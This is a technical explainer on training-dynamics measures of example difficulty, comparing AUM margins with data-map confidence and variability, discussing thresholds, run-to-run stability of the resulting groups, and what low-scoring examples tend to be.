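AUM and confidence rank the three invented photographs labelled DOG in the same order, with the golden retriever highest and the mislabelled bird lowest. Some agreement is likely because the gold label's softmax probability is linked to its margin at every epoch. But AUM averages margins and confidence averages probabilities, so the two measures can rank a pair of examples in opposite orders.

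### From margin to probability

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_y}$ gives

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}}$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term, $e^{-M}$, so $p_y = 1/(1+e^{-M})$. A margin of −3 gives a probability of 0.05, a margin of 0 gives 0.5, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95.

With $c$ classes, the sum has $c-1$ terms. The strongest rival contributes $e^{-M}$, and no other term can be larger. The sum is therefore close to $e^{-M}$ if the other rivals are far behind, and reaches $(c-1)e^{-M}$ if all the rivals tie:

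$$\frac{1}{1+(c-1)e^{-M}} \;\le\; p_y \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}$$

With three classes, the mislabelled bird's early margin of −3 means its probability of DOG is between 0.024 and 0.047. The actual value is just below the upper limit because CAT's logit is far below BIRD's.

The range of probabilities that a given margin allows widens as the number of classes grows. A margin of 2 allows any probability from 0.45 to 0.88 with ten classes, and from 0.07 to 0.88 with 100. In a dataset with 100 classes, an example with a margin of 2 can therefore have a lower probability than one with a margin of 1, which can reach 0.73. The lowest probabilities occur when all 99 other classes have equal logits, which is unlikely after the first few epochs, but several similar classes often have high logits for the same photograph.

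The relationship is simpler in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of $p_y/(1-p_y)$. At every epoch the log-odds lie between $M - \log(c-1)$ and $M$, so their average over training lies between $\mathrm{AUM} - \log(c-1)$ and AUM. With two classes, AUM equals the average log-odds of the gold label. With ten classes the two can differ by up to 2.2, and with 100 classes by up to 4.6, which is large for CIFAR-100, where AUMs ranged from about −7 to 5.

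At a single epoch, AUM's margin compares the gold label with only its strongest rival, while the softmax probability used in data maps compares it with every rival. This makes no difference when there are just two classes. *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models* (Park and Caragea, 2022) instead says that confidence measures only the output for the gold label, while AUM compares that output with the label the model predicts. This description overlooks the comparison that softmax already makes.

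### How averaging changes the order

Raising the margin from 0 to 1 raises a two-class probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. One epoch with a very large margin can therefore dominate AUM but barely affect confidence. The table shows four invented examples from a two-class dataset.

| Margins over four epochs | AUM | Confidence | Variability |
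|---|---|---|---|
| −3, 3, −3, 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8, −1, −1, −1 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0 |

AUM ranks the example with margins of 8, −1, −1 and −1 above the one with a steady margin of 1, which the network classifies correctly every time. Confidence ranks them the other way round. The order of the epochs affects none of the three measures, so suppose the 8 comes last. The network then predicts another class for three epochs before suddenly memorising the label, as it might with a wrong label. To reduce the risk of late memorisation inflating an example's AUM, Pleiss and colleagues stop before the first cut in the learning rate. Confidence is less affected, because one epoch out of $T$ can add at most $1/T$ to the average probability.

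Among the examples that the network fits worst, AUM is better than confidence at showing how strongly the network predicts a different label. Steady margins of −4 and −8 give AUMs that differ by 4, but the corresponding confidences are 0.018 and 0.0003, so close that a slightly less negative margin in one epoch could outweigh the difference. AUM may therefore help someone who has time to check only the few hundred most suspicious examples.

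Some researchers apply softmax before computing the margin, which removes most of this difference. With two classes, the gold label's probability minus its rival's is $2p_y - 1$, and averaging this ranks examples exactly as confidence does. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) computes AUM from probabilities, so its results for AUM may not hold for the original version. Lefort and colleagues use another version, which with two classes is zero whenever the network predicts the wrong class, however strongly.

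### Why AUM merges hard and ambiguous examples

An example with margins −3, 3, −3, 3 over training and one with margins 0, 0, 0, 0 both have an AUM of 0, so no threshold on AUM can separate them. The network alternates between misclassifying the first example and classifying it correctly, while the second stays tied between its assigned label and the strongest other class. A data map separates the two, with the first near the far right and the second halfway up the left edge.

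A single AUM threshold separates the easy examples above it from a mixture of examples to which the network gives low label probability throughout training and, if the threshold is high enough, examples whose label probability fluctuates. Reflecting this mixture, Pleiss and colleagues treat low-AUM examples as probably mislabelled, while Lefort and colleagues treat them as ambiguous.

Lefort and colleagues study images labelled by several people. They compute an AUM for each person's label, average these, giving more weight to the people they trust most for that image, and discard the 1%, 5% or 10% of images with the lowest averages. One photograph in their data shows a black cat whose face people often mistake for a deer's horns. If the annotators split between CAT and DEER, the network can't give both labels a large margin, so the average is low. The average can also be low because most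 annotators chose the same wrong label.

Cutting AUM into three bands instead of two would help somewhat, because the middle band would contain many ambiguous examples. High variability is possible only at middling confidence. But the middle band would also contain examples with a steady margin near zero, and examples whose labels the network doesn't predict at first but later memorises. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) describes AUM as a way to classify examples as easy, hard or mislabelled, but uses it only to find noisy labels.

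Researchers who want to sort examples into three groups usually use a data map. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), which compares ways of measuring difficulty, scores a data map's hard examples mainly by confidence and uses variability to identify the ambiguous ones. Pavlovic and colleagues counted an artificial digit as easy only if its confidence was above 0.7 and its variability was below 0.1. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026), language models write new training data patterned on examples from the easy, ambiguous and hard groups.

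A single AUM threshold can merge the hard-to-learn and ambiguous groups. How much information this loses depends on the dataset and the network. It loses little when the two groups contain nearly the same examples, as Du and colleagues found for large selections with capable models.

### Adding a second statistic to AUM

The margin's standard deviation over the epochs is the obvious counterpart to variability. An example with margins −3, 3, −3, 3 and one with margins 0, 0, 0, 0 both have an AUM of 0, but their standard deviations are 3 and 0.

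*Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to use the spread. It treats an example's margin as normally distributed and shows that an example with a large average margin can still be hard if the variance is large. For instance, a margin with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 is negative 16% of the time, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 is negative 2% of the time.

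However, the margin's spread doesn't measure the same thing as variability. The golden retriever's margins were 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the uncommon dog's were −1, 1, −1, 1 and 3. Both sets have a standard deviation of 1.50, but the retriever's variability is 0.13 and the uncommon dog's is 0.28. The retriever's margin varies because it keeps growing long after the network consistently predicts DOG, and softmax turns that growth into only small changes in probability. For small changes with two classes, variability is roughly the margin's standard deviation multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.05 at 0.95.

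The margin's spread is therefore more useful relative to AUM than alone. Dividing AUM by the margin's standard deviation gives 2.4 for the retriever, 0.4 for the uncommon dog and −1.0 for the bird. A value near zero means that the margin's fluctuations are large compared with its average, as expected for an ambiguous example. Another option is to count the margin's sign changes, which gives three for the uncommon dog, one for the bird and none for the retriever. Neither method seems to be commonly used with AUM to split examples into three groups.

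Park and Caragea combine AUM with data maps. They use confidence and variability to select the easy-to-learn third and the ambiguous third of a language dataset, then use AUM and threshold samples to remove probable labelling errors from each. On SNLI, this filtering cut the easy-to-learn subset from a third of the training set to a fifth.

It is doubtful that so many of SNLI's easiest pairs are mislabelled. One supposed error pairs "Two opposing wrestlers competing to pin one another" with "Two women are shopping in a boutique". Its gold label is contradiction, but Park and Caragea would have chosen neutral. Swayamdipta and colleagues illustrate easy-to-learn examples with another unrelated pair, about a girl with a rock and two men with a speech, and it is also labelled contradiction. SNLI's annotators apparently often treated unrelated scenes as contradictions, so the label on the wrestlers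 pair may follow that convention.

This filter also doesn't show that AUM catches errors that confidence misses. Park and Caragea compute AUM in a new training run on only the selected third, so the training set changes along with the measure. That matters because an example's margin depends on the other examples in the training set. A fair comparison would compute both measures from the same training run.

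An average or standard deviation over epochs discards their order. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) avoids this by giving the whole sequence of probabilities to a second model, which learns to recognise mislabelled examples. The paper reports that the gold label's probability is lower on average for mislabelled examples and varies more, especially in the second half of training, but that these differences aren't enough to identify individual errors precisely.

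### Two meanings of "ambiguous"

*Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022) criticizes data maps for not counting an example as ambiguous when its probability stays at 0.5. The paper focuses on tabular data such as medical records, where two patients with nearly identical records can have different outcomes. A model that can't tell these patients apart may never do better than an even guess, and the paper argues that such patients are the truly ambiguous ones.

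Their alternative starts from the arch that limits the data map:

$$\mu(1-\mu) = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_y^{(t)}\bigl(1-p_y^{(t)}\bigr)$$

The left side depends only on confidence. On the right, $\sigma^2$ is the square of variability, which Seedat and colleagues interpret as uncertainty about the model. They interpret the other term as uncertainty in the data, which more examples can't remove but better features can. The split is exact, but the interpretation is less certain because it treats the network's states at successive epochs as a sample of plausible models.

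Both examples with an AUM of 0 have a total uncertainty of 0.25. For the example with steady margins, all of it is data uncertainty. For the one with alternating margins, 0.205 is model uncertainty and 0.045 is data uncertainty. The two measures therefore rank the examples in opposite order of ambiguity. They still use the same information, because anyone with a data map can compute data uncertainty from confidence and variability without retraining.

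In practice, Seedat and colleagues would probably call both examples ambiguous. Their rule counts an example as easy if its confidence is high and hard if its confidence is low, in both cases only if its data uncertainty is below the median. Everything else is ambiguous, including any example whose confidence lies between the two thresholds.

*U-PASS* (2023) found a similar difference in sleep recordings, which a network sorted into five stages. The 1% of recordings with the most model uncertainty had the steepest learning curves and were mostly unusual or close to the border between stages. The 1% with the most data uncertainty had flat learning curves and were concentrated in N1, the least clearly defined stage. This suggests that further training can resolve much of the model uncertainty but not the data uncertainty.

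### Related measures of difficulty

Researchers have proposed many other scores for individual examples. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduced an error norm called EL2N, and *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) introduced pointwise V-information. The table compares these and three other measures with margin and confidence.

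| Measure | Definition | Relation to margin or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count | Number of times the prediction changes from right to wrong during training | Counts the margin's changes from positive to negative; at most $2T(1-\mu)$ over $T$ epochs |
| Error norm (EL2N) | Length of the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label early in training, averaged over runs | With two classes, $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$ in each run |
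| Variance of gradients | How much the gradients for the input pixels vary over training, averaged over pixels | No fixed relation; measures spread, as variability does, but at the input |
| Prediction depth | Number of layers after which the network's final prediction is effectively settled | Smaller when the top two logits are far apart |
| Pointwise V-information | $\log_2$ of the gold label's probability with the input, minus $\log_2$ of its probability without it | Increases with the gold label's probability; tracks confidence closely |

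The forgetting count uses information about order that AUM and data maps discard. It separates an example that the network learns once from one that it repeatedly learns and forgets, even when both occupy the same point on a data map. The limit in the table holds because each forgetting event requires a wrong prediction, and the gold label's probability is at most 0.5 whenever the prediction is wrong. An example with a confidence of 0.95 over 200 epochs can therefore have no more than 20 forgetting events. Paul and colleagues derive a similar limit for a simplified network. A count of zero can mean that the network knew the example from the start or that it never learned it. Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable only if the network learns it at some point. A variant called second-split forgetting measures what a network forgets when it later trains on different data.

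Paul and colleagues derived EL2N by asking how much removing one example from an update would change the loss on another. The length of the removed example's gradient limits the change, and EL2N approximates that length. EL2N measures the length of $p - e_y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For the mislabelled bird's early logits, this length is 1.34, close to the maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). Paul and colleagues average the score from one early epoch over ten separate runs, whereas AUM averages over many epochs of a single run.

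To find an example's prediction depth, Baldock and colleagues classify it after each layer by a vote among the 30 training examples whose representations at that layer are most similar to its own. The depth is the earliest layer at which the vote matches the network's final prediction and continues to match it in every later layer. On CIFAR-10 test images, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the difference between the two largest logits. This difference ignores the gold label, so it was 3 for the bird labelled DOG early in training, while the bird's margin was −3. Comparing an example's depth when it is in the training set with its depth when it is held out does take the label into account. A mislabelled example tends to have a small depth when held out, because it clearly looks like another class, and a large depth in training. This comparison takes a lot of compute, and Baldock and colleagues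 trained 250 networks for it.

Pointwise V-information compares two fine-tuned models, one of which is trained on empty inputs and so learns only how common each label is. With two equally common classes, it equals $1 - \log_2(1+e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the margin. It rises only from 0.97 to 1.00 bits as the margin goes from 4 to 8, but falls from −4.8 to −10.5 bits as the margin goes from −4 to −8. It therefore levels off like confidence for examples the model fits well, but keeps falling with the margin for examples it fits badly.

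Ethayarajh and colleagues compared pointwise V-information with a data map of SNLI's test set, which they drew by evaluating DistilBERT after every epoch. It followed confidence closely. Its average was highest for the most easy-to-learn 10% of examples, lower for the most ambiguous 10% and lowest for the most hard-to-learn 10%. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the two methods "orthogonal perspectives", which is true of variability but hardly of confidence. Pointwise V-information has a clearer advantage in that its average measures a whole dataset's difficulty in bits, which allows comparisons between datasets that raw AUMs don't.

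Much of what these scores measure overlaps. Kwok and colleagues found that a single component explains about 85% of the variation among ten of them. But variability wasn't one of the ten, and they say it is unclear how it relates to other proposed dimensions of difficulty, so their result is not a reason to drop variability from the data map.

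## How much the groups depend on the threshold and the training run

AUM and data maps score each training example, but the user has to choose the thresholds that divide the examples into groups. The scores also shift when the user retrains the network from new starting weights, so an example can change groups even if the thresholds stay the same.

### Six rules for placing a threshold

In this table, the "low group" is the set of examples below the threshold.

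| Rule | Size of the low group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Varies with the dataset | Can include many correctly labelled examples |
| Median | Always half | Includes examples that the model fits well |
| Fixed share, such as 33% | Whatever the user chose | Ignores how many labels are wrong |
| Percentile of the threshold samples | Varies with the dataset | Often rests on a few samples, and is too low for systematic errors |
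| Fitted mixture of two curves | Varies with the dataset | Real scores may not form two humps |
| Tuned value | Varies with the dataset | Needs trusted labels or planted errors |

Zero works badly as an AUM threshold when there are many classes, although it looks like the natural choice. On CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images have negative AUMs. A threshold of zero could therefore flag as many as 10,800 of the 27,000 correctly labelled images that Pleiss and colleagues used. If it did, more than a third of the flagged images would be correctly labelled, even if it also caught all 18,000 mislabelled ones.

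A fixed share makes subsets easy to compare because they all contain the same amount of data, so Swayamdipta and colleagues used 33% throughout. But the share does not depend on how many examples are hard or mislabelled. Their classifier for wrong labels flagged 31 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 in SNLI, while the hard-to-learn thirds of the two datasets contain roughly 13,000 and 183,000. Training can also fail if the share is too small, as it did when they shrank WinoGrande's ambiguous subset from 25% to 17%.

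Fitting a mixture of two curves lets the data determine the size of the group, and it works best when the scores form two humps with a gap between them. The real datasets that Pleiss and colleagues plotted had only one hump each, but wrong labels can be present, and score differently from correct ones, without forming a second hump. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, and the AUMs of correct and wrong labels follow normal curves of the same width. A second hump appears only if the centres of the two curves are more than about 3.3 standard deviations apart. With a smaller separation, the position of the cut depends heavily on the shape the user assumed for the curves.

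Fitting a mixture to the losses can flag a very different share of examples than using AUM with threshold samples. In tests by Pleiss and colleagues, the mixture flagged 15.5% of CIFAR-10 and 7.3% of CIFAR-100. AUM with threshold samples flagged 3.0% and 13.0%, which reverses the order of the two datasets. Some of the difference comes from using loss instead of AUM, not from how the threshold was set. On both datasets, test error rose with the mixture method and fell with AUM.

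A tuned threshold is the best option for someone with trusted labels. A user without them can plant errors and choose the threshold that best detects those errors. Donato de Souza and Zanchettin (2025), in *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples*, do this for six small tabular medical datasets. They change up to 25% of the target values at random, try six thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25, and keep the one with the highest average F1 score. Their scores come from Cleanlab, a tool based on confident learning, and from a version of Data-IQ they adapted to predict numbers instead of classes. As in other tests with planted errors, the threshold that works best may not suit the mistakes people make.

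### What a median split puts in the lower half

Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, split the training set at its median AUM. They call the upper half easy-to-learn and the lower half hard-to-learn or ambiguous. They then blend examples from the two halves into new training examples, to bring a language model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

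They fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks. SNLI has three classes. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, so there are two classes. In SWAG, it picks which of four sentences best continues a description. The last column gives the probability of the gold label for an example whose margin equals BERT's median at every epoch.

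| Dataset | Median AUM, BERT | Median AUM, RoBERTa | Gold label's probability at BERT's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.94–0.97 |
| QQP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.99 |
| SWAG | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.80–0.92 |

Consider an SNLI pair with a steady margin of 3. With three classes, its gold label's probability lies between

$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{-3}} = 0.91 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} = 0.95.$$

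BERT classifies this pair correctly at every epoch and always gives the label a probability of at least 91%. On a data map it would be near the top left corner, among the easy-to-learn examples. But 3 is below the median of 3.5, so the pair goes into the "hard-to-learn or ambiguous" half.

This must happen to a large part of the lower half. BERT was right on 90% of SNLI's test pairs. If it does at least as well on the pairs it trained on, it gets at most 10% of them wrong at the end of training, and these make up at most a fifth of the lower half. BERT gets the rest of the lower half right, though it may have taken an epoch or two to learn some of those pairs. An AUM of 3 can also come from margins of 0, 4 and 5, in which case the pair's label tied with another label in the first epoch.

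Training for only a few epochs adds to the uncertainty. Park and Caragea trained for at most three, so each AUM averages three margins or fewer. If the order of the training data lowers one of three margins by 1.5, the AUM drops by 0.5, which is enough to move a pair from 3.9, above the SNLI median, to 3.4, below it.

The median is still a reasonable choice for their purpose, because blending across two halves of equal size is simple and requires only that one half be easier than the other. They write that "other splits are possible" but report no test of one. Their closest experiment replaced the AUM split with a random division, which tests whether AUM helps but not where to cut. "The less easy half" would be a more accurate name for the lower group, since the split doesn't estimate how much of SNLI is hard.

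### The same accuracy from different examples

Pleiss and colleagues directly tested how the percentile used with threshold samples affects test error. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, the final test error was 41% with the 90th percentile and 39% with the 99th. Without added noise, the error hardly changed with the percentile. They conclude that the method is robust to this choice, which is fair if the aim is an accurate classifier.

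The difference of only two points in the error is much weaker evidence that the method flags the same images at both thresholds. If the AUMs of the 18,000 wrongly labelled images had the same distribution as those of the threshold samples, a cutoff at the 90th percentile would miss 10% of them, or about 1,800, and a cutoff at the 99th would miss 1%, or about 180. Some 1,600 mislabelled images would therefore change groups, along with an unknown number of correctly labelled ones.

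Accuracy can stay the same even when most of a group changes. Two random thirds of SNLI share only about a third of their pairs, but models trained on them should do about equally well. In the 2020 experiments, a model trained on a random third came within 0.7 points of one trained on the full dataset. When many examples teach a model roughly the same thing, it makes little difference which ones the user keeps.

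The same caution applies to tests that repeat the scoring. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) ranks CIFAR-10 images with three separately trained networks and then trains a classifier on a selection of them. Most of its experiments use the same three scoring networks throughout. When the researchers trained new ones for each of three runs, accuracy with one of the scores was 86.04%, compared with 85.93% for the fixed set, and 3.6% of the selected images had wrong labels in both cases. This is reassuring about the final classifier, but two selections could produce these figures without sharing most of their images.

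Group membership under AUM may be unstable because the cutoff, the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUM values, can depend on only a few samples. CIFAR-100 has about 446 threshold samples (45,000/101), of which only four or five lie above the 99th percentile. The number above it grows with class size and reaches several hundred for Clothing1M.

A threshold that depends on the fifth-highest of 446 values is imprecise. It has a 95% chance of falling between the true 97.7th and 99.6th percentiles. If the samples' AUMs are normally distributed, the standard error is about 0.18 standard deviations for the 99th percentile, 0.08 for the 90th and 0.05 for the mean. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* uses the mean as the threshold, which is steadier but more lenient.

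The size of the flagged group can be stable across runs even when the cut rests on few samples. Over four runs on CIFAR-100, Pleiss and colleagues removed 13.0% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, or about 400 images. On Tiny ImageNet, where the cut also rests on only about five samples, the standard deviation was 0.1 points. These figures give only the size of the group, so the runs may have flagged different images.

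### Forty runs of one network

To measure group membership directly, Kwok and colleagues trained 40 ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs each. They computed eight scores for each run, including AUM, average loss, forgetting count and the error norm EL2N. They averaged each score over five runs, did the same for a second set of five, and compared how the two averages ranked the examples.

Between 5% and 20% of the examples fell in different halves of the two rankings, depending on the score. In a training set of 50,000 images, that is 2,500 to 10,000 images. The median example moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places. The upper end of the 95% interval was between 10% and 40% of the dataset, or 5,000 to 20,000 places. These differences remained after averaging over five runs, while most people who compute AUM or draw a data map use only one.

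Examples in every part of the ranking can change rank between training runs. Hard examples have widely spaced scores, but those scores vary more from run to run. Easy examples' scores vary less, but they are so close together that a tiny change moves an example past many others. Kwok and colleagues conclude that, for every score they tested, most examples don't have a consistent rank.

AUM is one of the scores that vary least between runs, but this doesn't guarantee stable ranks. Kwok and colleagues found that scores with less variation also tend to give examples values that are closer together. They compute AUM from softmax probabilities, which limits the influence of any one epoch, so the original version may be somewhat less steady.

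Kwok and colleagues tested whether combining several scores from one run would cancel out the noise. They ranked examples on a single component that carries about 85% of the variation among ten such scores and to which all the scores contribute almost equally. This ranking was about as unstable as those from the individual scores.

A likely reason is that scores from the same run also share that run's random errors. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with eight different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data. Within a single run, the errors in EL2N and in data-map variability had a correlation of 0.28. If a run happens to fit one photograph late, the photograph will look difficult on both scores, so adding a second run helps more than adding a second score from the same run.

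Noise between runs also makes scores look more different than they are. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.64 between EL2N from one run and variability from another, and they estimate 0.88 after correcting for the noise in both. Someone who compares groups made with two scores from separate runs will therefore attribute to the choice of score changes that a new seed alone would have produced.

### From correlations to changed groups

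Researchers more often report a correlation between runs than the share of examples that change groups. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe confidence and variability as "fairly stable" because the average correlation between five runs on WinoGrande was at least 0.75 for both. Li and Ni found a correlation for variability of 0.84 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on CIFAR-10. For EL2N, which comes from a single epoch, they found 0.58 on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 on CIFAR-10. They left out the first five of 30 epochs when measuring variability, so their measure differs slightly from the original.

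A correlation of 0.75 sounds high, but it allows a good deal of movement. If the scores from two runs follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation determines how much of a group from the first run reappears in the second:

| Group | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.84 | Correlation 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest half | 77% | 82% | 94% |
| Lowest third | 69% | 75% | 91% |
| Lowest 5% | 44% | 55% | 84% |

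The top of the ranking behaves in the same way. If variability on WinoGrande has a correlation of 0.75 between runs, a second run would replace about three in ten of the examples in the ambiguous third. Small groups at the end of the ranking, which people use to look for wrong labels, are less stable. Real scores aren't normally distributed, so the figures are only a guide. If the lowest 5% consists mainly of glaring errors with scores far from the rest, more of it will reappear in a second run than the table shows.

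These figures seem hard to square with the correlation of about 0.98 that Pleiss and colleagues found between different networks' AUM rankings. But 40% of the labels in their data were wrong, which raises the correlation, and a short calculation shows by roughly how much. Suppose that every network ranks all the mislabelled images below all the correct ones. If $w$ is the rank correlation within each of these two sets, the correlation for the whole dataset is

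$$1 - (0.4^3 + 0.6^3)(1 - w) = 1 - 0.28\,(1 - w).$$

A total of 0.98 then requires $w$ to be about 0.93, which is probably a better guide to a dataset with few wrong labels. By the same normal approximation, about 12% of examples would change sides of a median split between two single runs, and about 5% between two averages over five runs. That 5% is at the bottom of the range that Kwok and colleagues found, where one of the steadier scores should be. The estimate is rough, since no network separates the two sets perfectly, but it suggests that the two papers' results are compatible.

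Averaging over runs helps by a predictable amount. If single runs have a correlation of $\rho_1$, averages over $K$ runs have a correlation of

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}.$$

If scores from single runs correlate at 0.75, averages over two runs correlate at 0.86 and averages over five at 0.94. Reaching 0.95 takes seven runs when the single-run correlation is 0.75, and four when it is 0.84. For EL2N on CIFAR-100, the single-run correlation is 0.58 and averaging five runs raises it to 0.87, which explains why Paul and colleagues averaged that score over ten runs.

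Scores from different runs can correlate much less within a class than across the whole dataset. Some classes are harder than others, and those differences reappear in every run, which raises the overall correlation. Li and Ni also estimated the reliability of two-run averages separately for each CIFAR-100 class, with about 500 images in each. In some classes the estimate was close to zero or slightly negative, which would mean that the ranking inside the class was nearly all noise, though estimates from two runs are imprecise. Someone who removes the lowest 10% of each class therefore can't assume that the rankings within classes are as stable as the overall ranking.

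### Other networks and other stopping points

Changing the architecture also shifts the scores, and averaging over runs doesn't remove the shift. Kwok and colleagues trained wider, narrower, deeper and shallower versions of two families of image networks, ResNet and VGG, 20 times each. For many examples, the average score differed between architectures by more than the variation between runs could explain. Changing from ResNet to VGG had a larger effect than making a ResNet deeper. With most of the scores, the eight most sensitive photographs were enough to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 without error.

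Pleiss and colleagues had taken their 98% correlation as evidence of the opposite, that AUM reflects the dataset and not the model. Their six networks were all ResNets or DenseNets, which resemble each other more than either resembles a VGG. The two papers also tested different things. With 20 runs per architecture, a statistical test can detect a shift that barely changes the overall ranking. AUM showed these shifts more clearly than most scores because it varies little between runs. So the overall order depends mostly on the data, while the placing of particular difficult images also depends on the network.

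The number of epochs has a more systematic effect, especially on variability. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, drew data maps of ImageNet after 60 and 90 epochs. As training continues, most examples move along the arch from the bottom left to the right-hand side and then to the top left. The examples with the highest variability at epoch 60 had moved towards the easy region by epoch 90, when harder examples had the highest variability.

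Two invented examples show why. The network gives the first example's label a probability of 0 for 30 epochs and 1 from then on. For the second example, the probability jumps from 0 to 1 after 45 epochs.

| Example | Confidence at epoch 60 | Variability at epoch 60 | Confidence at epoch 90 | Variability at epoch 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned after 30 epochs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Learned after 45 epochs | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

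The first example is more ambiguous if training stops at epoch 60, and the second is more ambiguous if the same run continues to epoch 90. For examples that a network learns once and doesn't forget, "ambiguous" largely means "learned about halfway through training", and the halfway point depends on when the user stops. Du and colleagues found that weak and strong models put different examples in the ambiguous third, which fits this explanation because the strong model reaches every stage earlier.

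Cho and colleagues also report that scores taken at a single point in training, such as EL2N, vary much more from run to run than scores that use the whole of training. This agrees with Li and Ni's figures. AUM and data maps use the whole of training, so they are more stable than many alternatives, though a single run of either is still noisy.

### What threshold sweeps have found

After reviewers asked how sensitive their groups were to the threshold, Donato de Souza and Zanchettin varied it while keeping the scores fixed. They drew six thresholds at random between 0.05 and 0.6 and counted the hard examples in the smallest and largest of their medical datasets. The count rose smoothly and almost linearly with the threshold. They take this as a sign that their threshold is a stable choice, and argue that further sensitivity tests are unnecessary because they have already tuned it.

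A straight line means that no gap divides the scores into two separate groups. If there were a gap, the count would level off while the threshold crossed it, and any threshold in the gap would give nearly the same group. Instead, equal increases in the threshold add about the same number of examples, so the user largely decides the size of the hard group. A small error in the threshold does little harm, but doubling the threshold could roughly double the group.

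The sweep has other limits. It counts hard examples without tracking which ones they are, although raising the threshold can only add examples to the group if the scores are fixed. The largest dataset has only about 3,500 training examples. When Donato de Souza and Zanchettin adapted Data-IQ, they replaced the gold label's probability with the predicted number, which makes it less clear what a low score means. On the smaller dataset, changing the share of planted errors at a fixed threshold changed the count considerably. The result is therefore suggestive for AUM and data maps but doesn't test either method.

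*CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods that clean image collections, is a better model for reporting such a test. It set the threshold for label errors with the help of three experts, then resampled the experts 1,000 times and recalculated the threshold each time. The 95% interval ran from 0.51 to 0.77, and the number of label errors across it ranged from about 5,300 to 6,500. The thresholds for near-duplicates and off-topic images didn't change, because the resampled experts always agreed on the few images that determined them. The scores are not based on training dynamics, but the same resampling would work for threshold samples.

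Some of the movement between groups can come from measurement rather than training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorts problems used in reinforcement learning for language models by how often a model solves them. It measures the overlap between two groups as the number of problems in both divided by the number in either. With 32 attempts per problem, the overlap was 0.751 between separately trained models and 0.798 between two tests of the same model. Retesting alone therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as separate training runs, because problems near the threshold fell on one side or the other by chance.

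AUM and data maps have less of this problem because a network gives the same logits every time for the same image and weights. Random flips and crops reintroduce some of it if the program records the logits during training. To measure this effect, a user can score the training images twice with a saved network, using new random crops each time, and compare the two rankings.

### A check before using the groups

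Anyone who plans to act on the groups can test them in two ways without further training. The first is to vary the threshold over a plausible range, such as the 90th to the 99th percentile of the threshold samples, or a quarter to a half of the data, and count the examples that change groups. The second applies if the threshold comes from threshold samples. The user can resample their recorded AUMs with replacement, keeping the set the same size, and recalculate the percentile, repeating this a thousand times. On CIFAR-100, this would show how much the threshold depends on the four or five samples with the highest AUMs.

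The remaining test is to repeat the training run with a new seed, and preferably new threshold samples, and apply the same rule again. Three runs give three pairs to compare. The figure to report is the share of examples that switch groups, but this can be misleadingly low when a group is small. If two runs each picked a random 5% of the dataset, only 9.5% of examples would switch, compared with 50% if each run picked a random half. It therefore helps to report also how much of the group reappears in the next run, which would be 5% and 50% in these two random cases. This second figure is easier to interpret when the group is a list of suspected errors.

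The repeated runs also improve the groups, because averaging the scores, or the ranks if the logits differ in scale, gives a steadier ranking than any single run. Examples that fall below the threshold in every run are the safest to treat as a group. A person could check those that switch, or they could stay in the training set if nobody has time. If there is only enough compute for one run, the sweep and the resampling are still possible, since both use an existing log.

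## What low-scoring examples turn out to be

A low AUM or low confidence means the network was slow to learn a label, or never learned it. At least four things can cause this, and they require different treatment.

| Cause | Example in a collection of animal photographs | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A bird labelled DOG | Correct the label or delete the photograph |
| Several defensible labels | A dog and a cat in one picture | Keep all the labels, or define the classes more clearly |
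| Rare but valid example | A dog of an uncommon breed | Keep it and collect more like it |
| Corrupted or foreign input | A black frame, or a scanned page of text | Delete it, unless the classifier will meet such inputs in use |

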